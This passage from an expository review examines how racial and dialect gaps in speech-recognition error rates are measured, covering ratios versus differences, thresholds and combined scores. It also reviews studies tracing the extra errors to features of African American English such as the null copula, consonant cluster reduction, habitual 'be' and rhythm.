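The choice of reference group can even determine whether a gap appears to grow or shrink. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) trained a Dutch recognizer on recordings of native adults, with and without distorted copies added for variety. They tested it on children, teenagers, older adults and two groups of non-native speakers, all talking to a machine. Adding the distorted copies lowered the WER for all five groups. But native teenagers, who already had the lowest WER, improved most, so the other groups' average gap from them rose from 13.2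 to 18.7 points. When the reference group was instead native adults in telephone conversations, the average gap for the five groups fell from 25.5 to 21.5 points.

Chance also tends to inflate the max/min ratio. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that when researchers estimate each group's rate from a sample, the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest groups are too large on average. This is because sampling error often pushes the highest measured rate above that group's true rate and the lowest below it.

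If seven groups all have a true WER of 5% and each measured rate has a standard error of half a point, the highest measured rate will average about 5.7% and the lowest about 4.3%. This gives a ratio of roughly 1.3 even though the groups are equal. With 21 groups, the ratio would be about 1.5. A ratio between two groups chosen in advance would average about 1. An ordinary bootstrap does not correct this, because resampling adds more noise. Lum and colleagues instead propose estimating the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to sampling noise.

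Grouping speakers by first language, Ginjala and colleagues report a max/min WER ratio of 15.05 for Whisper-small across 21 languages, with a WER of 14.3% for native French speakers and 1.0% for native Filipino speakers. They attribute the large ratios to Whisper's decoder. But they included every language with at least 50 recordings, and the average Fair-Speech participant made about 45, so one or two people could account for all of a language's recordings. The ratio may therefore reflect differences between a few individuals more than differences between first languages.

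### Why ratios rise as errors fall

If d is the absolute difference between two groups and w is the better-served group's WER, their ratio is

(w + d) / w = 1 + d / w

If the difference stays at five percentage points, the ratio is 1.2 when the better-served group's WER is 25%, 2 when it is 5%, and 6 when it is 1%. The ratio grows without limit as that WER approaches zero.

In practice, the difference usually shrinks too as recognizers improve. Whether the ratio rises or falls depends on which group's WER drops by the larger percentage. From wav2vec2-large to Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, WER drops by 80% for Black speakers and 89% for white speakers. The difference shrinks from 15.3 to 5.7 percentage points, but the ratio rises from 1.58 to 3.03.

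Health researchers know that a gap can shrink as a difference while growing as a ratio. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) gives the example of infant mortality in the United States, which fell for both Black and white infants after 1950. By 1988 the difference had shrunk from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, but the relative gap had grown from 64% to 107%. The paper also proves that when both groups' rates fall and the difference grows, the ratio must grow too. If the difference shrinks, the ratio can move either way.

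The Black–white ratio often rises, but not always. From the smaller to the larger Qwen model, the WER fell by 7% for white speakers and 23% for Black speakers, so the ratio fell from 3.67 to 3.03.

*Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) makes a stronger criticism of ratios. In its example, 20% of one group and 37% of another fail a test, a ratio of 1.85. If the examiners lower the pass mark until only 5% of the first group fails, about 13% of the second group will fail, and the ratio rises to 2.60 even though the groups haven't changed. The ratio of the first group's pass rate to the second's falls from 1.27 to 1.09, so whether inequality seems to have grown or shrunk depends on whether failure rates or pass rates are compared.

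Comparing accuracy (1 minus WER) instead of errors produces the same reversal in speech recognition. White speakers' accuracy is 1.26 times Black speakers' with wav2vec2-large and 1.06 times with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. By this measure the Qwen model is much closer to equality, although its ratio of error rates is almost twice that of wav2vec2-large.

Scanlan instead estimates how far apart two bell curves would have to be, in standard deviations, to produce the two groups' rates. In the test example, the distance is about 0.5 at both pass marks. The same method gives a distance of 0.42 for wav2vec2-large's WERs and 0.54 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's. If the distance had stayed at 0.42 while white speakers' WER fell to 2.8%, Black speakers would have had a WER of about 6.8% and the ratio would have been 2.4. On this estimate, the general drop in errors accounts for more than half of the rise in the ratio,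 and a real difference between the two models accounts for the rest. The method is only approximate for WER because it assumes that each word is either right or wrong, so it does not account for insertions.

A very inaccurate recognizer can look fair because high error rates leave little room for a large ratio. If the best-served group has a WER of 50%, the ratio can't exceed 2 unless insertions push another group's WER above 100%. A recognizer that returned only blank transcripts would have a WER of 100% for every group, giving a difference of zero and a ratio of 1, both of which indicate parity. Ginjala and colleagues call the result for wav2vec2-large "low-accuracy parity". They also found that the max/min ratio fell for all nine models when they silenced 30% of the audio.

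### Transcripts above a threshold

Average WER doesn't show how errors are spread across transcripts. Two groups can have the same average even if one gets consistently mediocre transcripts and the other gets mostly good ones and a few that are useless. The useless ones may matter most to someone who relies on captions.

In the 2020 audit, Koenecke and colleagues also counted unusable transcripts. They classed a snippet's transcript as unusable if its WER, averaged over the five recognizers, was above 0.5. This was true of 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers' snippets, a ratio of about 14. The ratio of the average WERs was 1.8.

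They conclude that the disparities are in this sense "even larger" than the averages indicate. That is true of the ratio at this threshold, but the ratio depends heavily on the threshold. The first two rows of this table are rough estimates that assume bell curves with the published averages and the published shares above 0.5.

| Threshold | Black speakers' snippets above it | White speakers' snippets above it | Difference (points) | Ratio |
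|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (estimate) | 77% | 47% | 30 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 (estimate) | 40% | 7.3% | 33 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 (published) | 23% | 1.6% | 21 | 14 |

The ratio climbs steeply as the threshold rises because little of the white speakers' distribution lies above a high threshold. The absolute difference is less sensitive to the threshold and is largest at thresholds in the middle. Koenecke and colleagues plotted the shares for every threshold, so readers can choose one that suits their use. A researcher searching interviews for keywords might tolerate a WER of 0.3, but a voice command can fail if a single word is wrong.

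The 23% is also based on an average across five recognizers, so it is not the failure rate of any single product. The share of unusable transcripts was probably much higher with Apple's recognizer, the least accurate of the five, than with Microsoft's.

### Scores that combine accuracy and fairness

Some researchers combine accuracy and the gap in a single score so that they can rank recognizers. *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Fairness* (2026), which is about speakers with cleft lip and palate, uses a simple one:

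score = −α × (average of the two groups' WERs) − β × (difference between them)

The researcher chooses the weights α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score for Black and white speakers equals the negative of the worse-served group's WER, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (−8.5) scores higher than Whisper-large-v3 (−10.2). With β = 1, Whisper-large-v3 scores higher, at −10.7 compared with −11.3 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

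A weight above half of α also has the perverse effect of improving the score when the recognizer gets worse for the better-served group and stays the same for the other, because the smaller difference outweighs the higher average error rate. Lin and colleagues advise researchers to state such weights explicitly because choosing them involves value judgments.

Rai and colleagues use a more elaborate score for their ASR-FAIRBENCH leaderboard. They calculate it in five steps:

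1. A Poisson regression predicts a WER for each group, for example each ethnicity.
2. Each group gets a score of 100 × (1 − (its WER − lowest WER) / (highest WER − lowest WER)).
3. A weighted average of these scores gives a category score, for example for ethnicity.
4. If the differences within a category are statistically significant (p < 0.05), they multiply its score by p/0.05.
5. They average the categories into an overall fairness score and calculate the final score as 10 × log₁₀(overall fairness score / WER).

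The second step removes information about the size of the gap. The best-served group gets a fraction of 0 and a score of 100, and the worst-served group gets a fraction of 1 and a score of 0, whether their WERs are 4.0% and 4.1% or 4% and 40%. If all groups had the same WER, the formula would divide zero by zero.

With two groups, such as men and women, the category score before any penalty is the better-served group's weight times 100. If the weights are the groups' shares of the recordings, which the paper does not specify, the gender score will be near 50 for every recognizer. With more groups, the score also depends on where the others fall between the best-served and worst-served groups. Using the WERs from the 2026 benchmark and weighting by recordings, I get an ethnicity score of about 62 for wav2vec2-large and 66 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, although their Black–white differences are 15.3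 and 5.7 points.

The penalty in step 4 depends on the strength of the evidence for a gap. At p = 0.04 a category keeps 80% of its score, and at p = 0.0005 it keeps 1%. A larger test set makes the p-value of any real gap smaller, so a recognizer with the same gap would score worse if it were tested on more speakers. A large gap in a small test could go unpenalized. The paper does not give the p-values behind its leaderboard, so readers cannot tell how much the penalty affected the results.

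In the last step, halving the WER or doubling the fairness score raises the final score by 3 points. Among the five models on the published leaderboard, fairness scores range from 43 to 65, which can change the final score by less than 2 points. WERs range from 0.06 to 0.48, which can change it by about 9. The ranking therefore mostly reflects accuracy. Fairness changed the order of only one pair, putting wav2vec2-large (WER 0.43) just ahead of HuBERT-large (0.40).

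### A test for comparing two recognizers

*FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) measures fairness separately from accuracy. Most of the team worked at Axon, which makes police body cameras, and they tested 12 recognizers on speech that imitated police work. For each recognizer, they averaged the absolute differences between each subgroup's WER and the recognizer's overall WER.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two recognizers by taking the difference between their distances for each subgroup, ranking these differences by size, and adding up the ranks that favor each recognizer. If one sum is much larger than the other, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The test needs a fair number of groups. In a face recognition example with four groups, Wang and colleagues get p = 0.25, but p would have been 0.125 even if all four groups had favored the same system.

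The speech from single speakers had 71 subgroups, such as Southern women or Asian teenagers, one for each possible pair of labels for sex, age, race and accent. Every speaker therefore belongs to six subgroups. The test treats these overlapping subgroups as independent, which probably makes its p-values too small. Another drawback is that the test ignores the direction of a difference, so a subgroup with unusually few errors counts against a recognizer as much as one with unusually many.

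### Reasons to report both differences and ratios

The best argument for absolute differences is that they show how many extra errors people have to deal with. In a 1,000-word transcript, a Black speaker would on average get 153 more errors than a white speaker with wav2vec2-large and 57 more with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. A WER of 0.3% against 0.1% is also a ratio of 3, but it means only two extra errors in 1,000 words. Moonesinghe and Beckles describe a similar problem in public health, where a list of the ten largest disparities by relative size left out heart disease and stroke, two of the conditions that shorten lives most.

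Ratios are better for comparing tests of different difficulty. In the 2020 audit, the Black–white difference was 12 points with Microsoft's recognizer and 22 with Apple's, but the ratios were 1.8 and 2.0. Black speakers got about twice as many errors as white speakers with both. Ratios also show whether error rates are falling proportionally for all groups. As all error rates approach zero, the difference has to shrink, even if one group still gets three times as many errors as another.

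Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's WER with a relative measure. Moonesinghe and Beckles similarly advise health researchers to consider both absolute and relative disparities. Patel and colleagues prefer a relative measure with the best-served group as the reference, but they also want each group's error rates reported, with medians and standard deviations.

Publishing every group's WER is the most useful of these practices, because readers can calculate any difference or ratio from the group rates but cannot recover the rates from a ratio. A max/min ratio of 3 could mean 9% against 3% or 60% against 20%. To find the share of unusable transcripts or compute a confidence interval that accounts for speakers, readers also need the number of errors and reference words in each utterance and an anonymous speaker label.

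## Which features of speech cause the extra errors

Four main features of a group's speech could cause the extra errors, but the group's error rate alone does not show which ones do. Speakers may use words missing from the recognizer's vocabulary, such as local names. They may use grammar that is rare in its training text, as in "he a pastor". They may pronounce familiar words differently, as in "tes" for "test". Their rhythm and intonation, which linguists call prosody, may also differ. Unfamiliar words and grammar mainly affect the recognizer's dictionary and language model, while pronunciation and prosody mainly affect its acoustic model. Knowing the cause therefore helps developers decide which part to improve.

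### Vocabulary and grammar in the 2020 audit

Koenecke and colleagues tested vocabulary first. They could not see the companies' word lists, so for each recognizer they collected every word that appeared in its output. Google's recognizer produced 8,852 different words, which covered 98.7% of the 104,486 words that Black speakers said and 98.6% of the 98,653 words that white speakers said. Coverage was 98% to 99% for both groups with all five recognizers.

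Vocabulary cannot explain the gap. Even if every word missing from Google's list caused two errors, those errors would add less than three percentage points to either group's WER, and the increase would be slightly larger for white speakers.

To test grammar, Koenecke and colleagues used three public language models, Transformer-XL, GPT and GPT-2, in place of the companies' own. They measured how well each one predicted the human transcripts, using a standard measure called perplexity:

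perplexity = exp(−(log p₂ + log p₃ + … + log p_N) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to word i, given the words before it. If a model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, which is equivalent to choosing each word from 50 equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict.

| Average perplexity | Black speakers | White speakers |
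|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |

All three models predicted Black speakers' words better than white speakers' words. Koenecke and colleagues think this is partly because Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651, compared with 6,280 for white speakers), and a smaller vocabulary is usually easier to predict.

The result was the opposite for sentences with a null copula. Koenecke and colleagues took five such phrases from the interviews and compared GPT-2's perplexity for each one before and after adding the missing "is" or "are".

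| Phrase as spoken | Perplexity as spoken | Perplexity with "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| he a pastor | 305 | 67 |
| we going to the arc | 190 | 88 |
| we able to fight for the cause | 54 | 51 |
| where they from | 570 | 20 |
| have you decided what you going to sing | 106 | 25 |

The mainstream version always had the lower perplexity, but the difference ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 28. These figures are averages per word, whereas a recognizer compares whole sentences. Raising the perplexity to the power of the number of predicted words gives a figure for the whole sentence. That figure is 570², or about 325,000, for "where they from" and 20³, or 8,000, for "where are they from". Under GPT-2, the mainstream question is therefore about 40 times as probable as the AAE one.

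Whether "he a pastor" or the mainstream "he's a pastor" is more probable under GPT-2 depends on how one counts "he's". If it is one word, the mainstream version is about 21 times as probable (305²/67²). But GPT-2 normally splits "he's" into two pieces, which makes the AAE version about three times as probable (67³/305²). The perplexities, 305 for the AAE version and 67 for the mainstream one, are therefore weaker evidence that GPT-2 gives mainstream grammar a higher probability than they seem.

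The average perplexities don't show whether grammar causes some of the extra errors either. Most of what anyone says contains no dialect grammar, so a model could predict AAE grammar badly and still have a low average perplexity for Black speakers. The companies' own language models may also have behaved differently from GPT-2, which was trained on web pages rather than speech.

### Identical phrases from both groups

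Koenecke and colleagues then held the words constant. They found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said.

| WER on identical phrases | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
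| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

They concluded that the gap comes mainly from the acoustic models, because wording could not explain a difference between identical phrases.

The ratio supports them, since it is about 2 on the phrases and was 1.8 on the full snippets. The absolute difference is only about 10 points, compared with 16 on the full snippets, but differences usually shrink as error rates fall. The phrases consist of very common words, so the WER for white speakers also fell by almost half, from 0.19 to 0.10. The smaller difference therefore doesn't show that grammar and vocabulary account for the other six points.

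The matching removed most AAE grammar from the test, which is a more serious limitation. The test could include "He a pastor" only if a white Californian had said it too. It shows that sound alone can produce a large gap, but it cannot show how much AAE grammar adds to the gap in sentences that contain it.

"Sound" also includes recording quality. Li and colleagues got better results with a film of Princeville residents, so some of the gap on identical phrases may come from the Princeville cassettes.

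### Dialect density

To find out whether AAE itself raised the error rate, Koenecke and colleagues measured dialect density. A linguist familiar with AAE listened to 150 snippets, 50 from each of the three sites with Black speakers, and counted the dialect features in each. One speaker from Princeville said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". The linguist counted five features:

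- "at" without its final consonant;
- "that" with a stop consonant, similar to a "d", at the beginning;
- "Enterprise" with a vowel in place of the "r" in "enter";
- "name" without a plural "-s";
- "done" to mark a completed action.

The snippet has 13 words, so its dialect density is 5/13, or 0.38. As a check, two other linguists each scored ten snippets, and their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74.

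Error rates rose with dialect density, although the article gives only a plot and a fitted line, not a correlation coefficient. Men also had a higher average density (0.13) than women (0.096), which fits the higher error rates of Black men in the audit. But density was highest in Princeville, so the cassettes could also explain part of the relationship between density and error rates. Comparing snippets within one site would avoid this problem.

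The same counts allow a rough estimate of how much grammar could contribute to the gap. The average coded snippet had 47 words, 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features, which is about 7.4 and 1.1 features per 100 words, respectively. The gap between Black and white speakers was 16 errors per 100 words. If each grammatical feature caused two extra errors, grammar would account for only about two of the 16.

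This supports Koenecke and colleagues' emphasis on sound, at least for the average speaker in their sample. But it also suggests that the listed pronunciation features explain only part of the extra errors. To account for the other 14 errors, each occurrence of a feature would have to cause about two errors, although most affect a single word. Differences the linguist did not count, including recording quality, probably contributed too.

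Dialect density gives every feature the same weight, counting a missing "is" and a softened "r" as one each, so it cannot show which features cause the most errors. To measure a single feature's effect, researchers have to compare speech with and without it.

### The null copula and consonant cluster reduction

Mojarad and Tang did this for one grammatical feature, the null copula, and one pronunciation feature, consonant cluster reduction. They ran 10,036 CORAAL utterances from 223 speakers through five recognizers: two Kaldi systems, two sizes of wav2vec 2.0 and the smallest English version of Whisper. To give the recognizers some context, they kept each utterance in a longer stretch of audio, with at least five utterances by the same speaker before it and five after it.

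They divided the utterances into three sets:

| Set | Utterances | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters only | 4,891 | Reduced clusters or full ones |
| Copula only | 2,706 | "Is" or "are" absent or present |
| Both | 2,439 | All four combinations |

They also scored the transcripts at two levels. At the utterance level, they calculated the WER of everything the speaker said between two pauses. At the token level, they checked only whether the recognizer got the word with the cluster exactly right. They could not do this for the null copula because a missing word has no place in the reference transcript. They then used regressions with an effect for each speaker to estimate how much each feature mattered, holding age group and gender constant.

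| | Overall WER (%) | Odds ratio for exact transcription, full vs. reduced cluster | Extra WER with a reduced cluster (points) | Extra WER with a null copula (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training | 55.3 | 2.16 | 0.3 | 13.6 (10.6–16.7) |
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training | 56.4 | 2.14 | 0.8 | 9.7 (7.3–12.1) |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9 | 1.93 | 1.7 | 11.1 (8.2–14.2) |
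| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1 | 1.56 | 2.9 | 13.0 (10.3–16.0) |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5 | 1.23 | 0.5 | 11.7 (9.4–14.2) |

Every recognizer was more likely to get a word right if the speaker pronounced the whole cluster. An odds ratio of 2.16 means, for example, that if a recognizer transcribes 60% of reduced words exactly, it transcribes about 76% of full ones exactly. But the effect on the WER of the whole utterance was small, and statistically significant only for the larger wav2vec 2.0 model.

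These two results are compatible because WER averages errors over all the words in an utterance. If a recognizer misses a particular word 16 percentage points more often, the WER of a ten-word utterance rises by only 1.6 points. A study that reported only WER could therefore miss a feature that often causes errors on individual words.

Mojarad and Tang also ran an analysis with one row for every cluster and found larger effects on WER, up to 3.2 points. However, an utterance such as "They just told me the best idea" has three clusters, so its WER counted three times. In utterances with only one cluster, the effect was again significant only for the larger wav2vec 2.0 model.

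### How reliable the cluster labels are

The cluster results depend on labels that are not very reliable. CORAAL's transcripts spell "tes" as "test", so they do not show which clusters speakers reduced. Mojarad and Tang labeled the clusters with a forced aligner, a program that matches a transcript to the audio. They gave it two pronunciations of each word, with and without the last consonant, and the program selected the one that fit better.

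To check the aligner's choices, two people labeled 2,714 of the same words by ear. The aligner agreed with the first person on 64.0% of the words and with the second on 41.1%, and the two people agreed with each other on 60.3%. Mojarad and Tang also report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.29 between the aligner and the first person, 0.06 between the aligner and the second, and 0.18 between the two people.

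They conclude that reduction is hard to label because it is a matter of degree. A speaker can weaken a "t" without dropping it. Random labeling errors would mix reduced and full words and make the effect look smaller than it is, but these errors may not be random. When the audio is unclear, the aligner may miss a "t" that the speaker pronounced, and the recognizer is also more likely to get the word wrong. This would make cluster reduction look more harmful than it is. Measuring the effect accurately would require careful labels from several trained listeners.

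The null copula labels are much better, because CORAAL's transcripts leave out "is" and "are" where the speaker did. Mojarad and Tang combined hand-coded examples with a text classifier that made one mistake in 300 test cases, then checked its output by hand.

### Do the two features compound each other?

After a recognizer gets one word wrong, it has less context for identifying the next, so two dialect features in the same utterance could cause more errors than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if a null copula alone added 10 points to the word error rate and a reduced consonant cluster alone added 2, an utterance with both could have an error rate more than 12 points higher.

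Mojarad and Tang found no sign of compounding. In all five systems, the best estimate of the combined effect was one to three points below the sum of the separate effects. The 95% intervals were also consistent with a combined effect about eight points below the sum or four points above it. The test had little power to detect compounding, because reduced clusters barely raised WER on their own.

The token-level test is more informative, and it also showed no compounding in any system. When Mojarad and Tang split the data by type of copula, the only significant result was that the larger wav2vec 2.0 model made more errors on reduced clusters in sentences such as "they walking". But they ran 30 tests in total, and one or two would be significant by chance, so they treat this result only as a lead.

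### Why a missing word raises WER by itself

The 10 to 14 point increase in WER for the null copula appears to be strong evidence that grammar matters, though part of it could come from how WER is calculated. WER divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, so leaving out a word can raise it even if the number of errors stays the same. One error in "they are walking too fast" gives a WER of 20%, while one error in "they walking too fast" gives 25%.

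| What the recognizer does | WER with "are" spoken | WER without "are" |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "they are walking too fast" for both | 0/5 = 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Writes each speaker's words, but with "working" for "walking" | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Writes "they are working too fast" for both | 1/5 = 0.20 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

In the second row, the recognizer makes one mistake for each speaker, but WER is five points higher for the speaker who doesn't say "are". In the third row, an added "are" and the smaller denominator together raise that speaker's WER by 30 points.

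With e errors in an utterance of n words, dropping one word that the recognizer would have transcribed correctly raises the WER by

e/(n − 1) − e/n = (e/n) / (n − 1)

For an eight-word utterance, this is about 4 points (28.5/7) at Whisper's overall WER of 28.5%, and about 8 points at the larger Kaldi system's 55.3%. These would be substantial parts of the measured effects, which are 11.7 and 13.6 points respectively.

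The true contribution is probably smaller, because recognizers sometimes get "are" wrong and many speakers say "they're" rather than "they are". Since "they're" counts as one word, "they're walking" and "they walking" have the same length. Researchers could remove the problem by leaving "is" and "are" out of the scoring and comparing errors on the remaining words.

In the token-level results, all five recognizers were less likely to transcribe the word with the cluster exactly when there was a null copula elsewhere in the utterance. The odds of an exact transcription were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when the speaker had said "is" or "are". The higher WER therefore does not come only from an added "is" or from shorter references, which reduce the denominator.

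Differences between recordings could still explain some of the link between null copulas and errors. The utterances came from eight sets of interviews, the earliest recorded in Detroit in 1966 and the latest in Georgia in 2019, and the proportion with a null copula differed among them. Mojarad and Tang acknowledge that their regressions had no term for which set an utterance came from. The regressions did include an effect for each speaker, which removes some of this difference, but probably not all. Comparing utterances with and without the copula from the same person would be a better test.

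### Habitual "be"

Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied the habitual "be" of AAE, which makes it easier to separate the effects of grammar from those of pronunciation. "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. This "be" sounds the same as the ordinary "be" in "I'll be in my office", so a recognizer that gets the habitual "be" wrong more often is probably reacting to the surrounding grammar.

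They found 376 examples of habitual "be" and 2,974 of ordinary "be" in CORAAL and ran them through Google's online recognizer and DeepSpeech, an open system. They tried each example twice, once with only the utterance and once with the speaker's full turn. A transcript counted as correct only if it kept the type of "be", so "I'll be in my office" was wrong if the speaker had said "I be in my office".

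| Correct transcriptions of "be" (%) | Google | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "be", utterance only | 71.6 | 39.2 |
| Habitual "be", utterance only | 32.7 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary "be", full turn | 76.9 | 49.3 |
| Habitual "be", full turn | 28.5 | 14.9 |

Both recognizers did far worse on habitual "be" than on ordinary "be". The difference remained when Martin and Tang controlled for the speed of speech, background noise, the number of surrounding words and the error rate on those words. Giving Google's recognizer a full turn as context improved its results for ordinary "be" but made them slightly worse for habitual "be". This would be expected if its language model used the context to favor mainstream grammar.

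Words near habitual "be" also had more errors. In single utterances, Google's WER for the words before "be" was 0.55 when "be" was habitual and 0.37 when it was ordinary. For the words after it, the rates were 0.48 and 0.35. Martin and Tang suggest a "domino effect", in which one wrong word leads the language model to choose others. In a regression that also included whether "be" was transcribed correctly, habitual "be" added only about nine points before the word and four after it, and the four points were not clearly different from zero. But this regression may understate the effect, because a misheard "be" can itself cause errors nearby.

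These results qualify the 2020 audit's conclusion that the problem lies in the acoustic models. A grammatical feature can cause many errors where it occurs, even if it adds little to the average WER. CORAAL had more than 105 hours of audio at the time, so habitual "be" came up less than four times an hour. At roughly 10,000 words an hour, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the average WER even if each example caused five errors. The effect would be far larger for someone who uses it in every other sentence.

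### What a language model adds

A direct way to separate the two parts of a recognizer is to change the language model and leave the acoustic part alone. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) did this by running the larger wav2vec 2.0 model with and without a language model. They transcribed 34 hours of interviews that linguists had recorded with 68 people in Washington, DC, in 1968 and 1969, and looked at words with final consonant clusters and words ending in "-ing", which many speakers pronounce as "-in".

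The researchers wanted to know how often the recognizer confused a word with a "neighbor", a word that differs by only one sound. Shorter words tend to have more neighbors. The reduced form "tes", for example, has 21, including "guess" and "ten".

| Errors on the selected words | No language model | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 12,734 | 8,283 |
| Confusions with a neighbor | 1,006 (7.9%) | 277 (3.3%) |

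The language model cut all errors by 35% and confusions with neighbors by 72%. Context evidently helps a recognizer choose between "test" and "guess". However, Mojarad and Tang had trained the language model on transcripts that included the interviews used to test it, so the improvement on new speech would be smaller.

Adding the language model hardly changed the penalty for reduced pronunciation. A reduced cluster was associated with 2.6 more WER points without the model and 3.1 with it. For "-ing" words, the figures were 4.0 and 3.0. Even a language model with an unfair advantage did not remove the effect of pronunciation, which supports the view that much of the problem lies in the acoustic part of the system. The neighbor counts also show that fewer than 10% of the errors were simple confusions between similar words.

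### Vowels and consonants in four communities

Researchers can also start from the errors and trace them back to sounds. Wassink listened to speech that a Microsoft recognizer had transcribed wrongly for 16 speakers in Washington State and noted which sound had apparently caused each error. Preliminary results from 2021 include "pin" for "pen", "done" for "dawn" and "had" for "head" among the African American speakers, "sheet" for "cheat" among the ChicanX speakers, and "Madison" for "medicine" among the Yakama speakers.

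The published version (Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew, 2022) linked 20% of all errors to 18 pronunciation variables. The other 80% must have had causes that those variables did not cover. In the preliminary results, many errors involved names, words run together in fast speech, and pronunciation differences that were not specific to any dialect.

An error can coincide with a dialect feature without resulting from it, so the 20% is also not quite an estimate of how many errors the variables cause. Measuring their effect would also require knowing how often speakers used the feature and the recognizer still got the word right. The sample included only three African American speakers, so it is weak evidence about AAE in particular.

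In a study of the same region, Scott and colleagues make the stronger claim that differences in vowels, rather than vocabulary or grammar, are a primary source of bias in commercial recognizers. They point especially to speakers who pronounce "pen" and "pin" alike, and to speakers who distinguish "caught" from "cot", which many people in the western United States pronounce the same way.

Their data do not support this conclusion well. All speakers read the same words inside the same phrase, so the test could not have found an effect of grammar. The paper's counts for the two vowel features and cluster reduction are also tiny:

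| Four recognizers combined | African American speakers | Caucasian American speakers |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 6,305 | 4,951 |
| Errors that coincided with one of the three features | 36 | 26 |
| Share of all errors | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The recognizers made 1,354 more errors for the African American speakers, but only 10 more that coincided with these features. Scott and colleagues found that error rates fell by 42% to 54% when they scored individual sounds instead of words, and they take this as evidence that the acoustic models are at fault. But scoring by sound gives partial credit for any word that resembles the right one, so it would lower the error rate whatever caused the mistakes. Their results are consistent with an effect of vowels but do not show its size.

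### Rhythm

Prosody is the remaining candidate. In *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai and Holliday (2023) asked 20 Black teenagers and 19 white speakers to read the same paragraph aloud. They cut the recordings into 496 phrases and transcribed them with a commercial Deepgram recognizer. The WER was about 8 percentage points higher for the Black speakers.

Lai and Holliday then calculated seven measures of rhythm for each phrase. The most important was VarcoV, the standard deviation of the vowel lengths in a phrase divided by their average. It was lower for the Black speakers, which means their vowels were more even in length. They suggest that this may be because AAE speakers often pronounce the vowel in words like "time" as a single, shorter sound.

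Phrases with more variable vowels had higher error rates among the Black speakers but tended to have lower ones among the white speakers. Lai and Holliday conclude that rhythm helps explain the errors for AAE speakers and that developers should add timing information to acoustic models.

Vowel variability may explain why some phrases by Black speakers are harder to transcribe than others, but it does not explain the gap between the groups. Black speakers had less variable vowels on average, and among them this was associated with fewer errors. The pattern predicts that their error rate would have been higher if they had spoken with the more variable rhythm of the white speakers.

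The relationship also seems to be weak. The paper reports that the regression explained 45% of the variation in WER (R² = 0.45), but its test statistic, F(3, 488) = 16.20, implies only about 9%, and that includes variation due to the difference between the groups. The Black speakers were also younger than the white speakers (15 to 19 years old versus 19 to 61) and were recorded at school rather than over the internet. Prosody remains a plausible cause, but this study cannot separate its effect from those of age and recording conditions.

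### Separating dialect from race

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Black speakers, so it doesn't show whether recognizers would make the same errors for white speakers who use the same features. Appalachian English, which many white people in the mountains of the eastern United States speak, could help answer this. Mojarad and Tang cite research by the linguist Walt Wolfram showing that its speakers also reduce consonant clusters. Like speakers of AAE, they do so more often before a consonant than before a vowel.

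If dropping the final "t" in "test" causes a recognition error, it should do so whether the speaker is a white person from West Virginia or a Black person from Washington, DC. Research on another dialect with mostly white speakers suggests that dialect alone can cause errors. In a 2025 study of Newcastle English, spoken in northeast England, Serditova, Tang and Steffens traced most errors to local pronunciation and some to local words and grammar. These features explained the errors better than the speakers' age or gender did, according to Mojarad and Tang's summary of the study.

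A direct test would be to record Black and white speakers from the same region with the same equipment, label reduced consonant clusters by ear, and compare how often a recognizer gets the same words right. If the two groups had equal error rates when words were reduced, and equal error rates when they were pronounced in full, the gap would come from how often each group reduces clusters. If Black speakers had higher error rates in both cases, the cause would have to be something else in their speech, such as vowels, voice quality or prosody.

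## Training data, model design and whether newer systems close the gap

The usual explanation for the racial gap is that too few training recordings contain African American English (AAE). Someone who grew up around AAE hears "tes" and "test" as the same word, but a recognizer has to learn this from its training recordings.

Training adjusts a model to make its average loss as small as possible, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the human transcripts. If a share s of the training data is AAE, then

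average loss = s × (loss on AAE) + (1 − s) × (loss on other speech)

With s = 0.02, a change that lowers the loss on AAE by 1 unit still raises the average loss if it raises the loss on other speech by more than about 0.02 units. A large enough model can often learn both kinds of speech without getting worse at either, but it still has few AAE examples to learn from. Developers then usually pick the version with the lowest average WER, and that average also gives AAE very little weight.

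### How little AAE the training data contain

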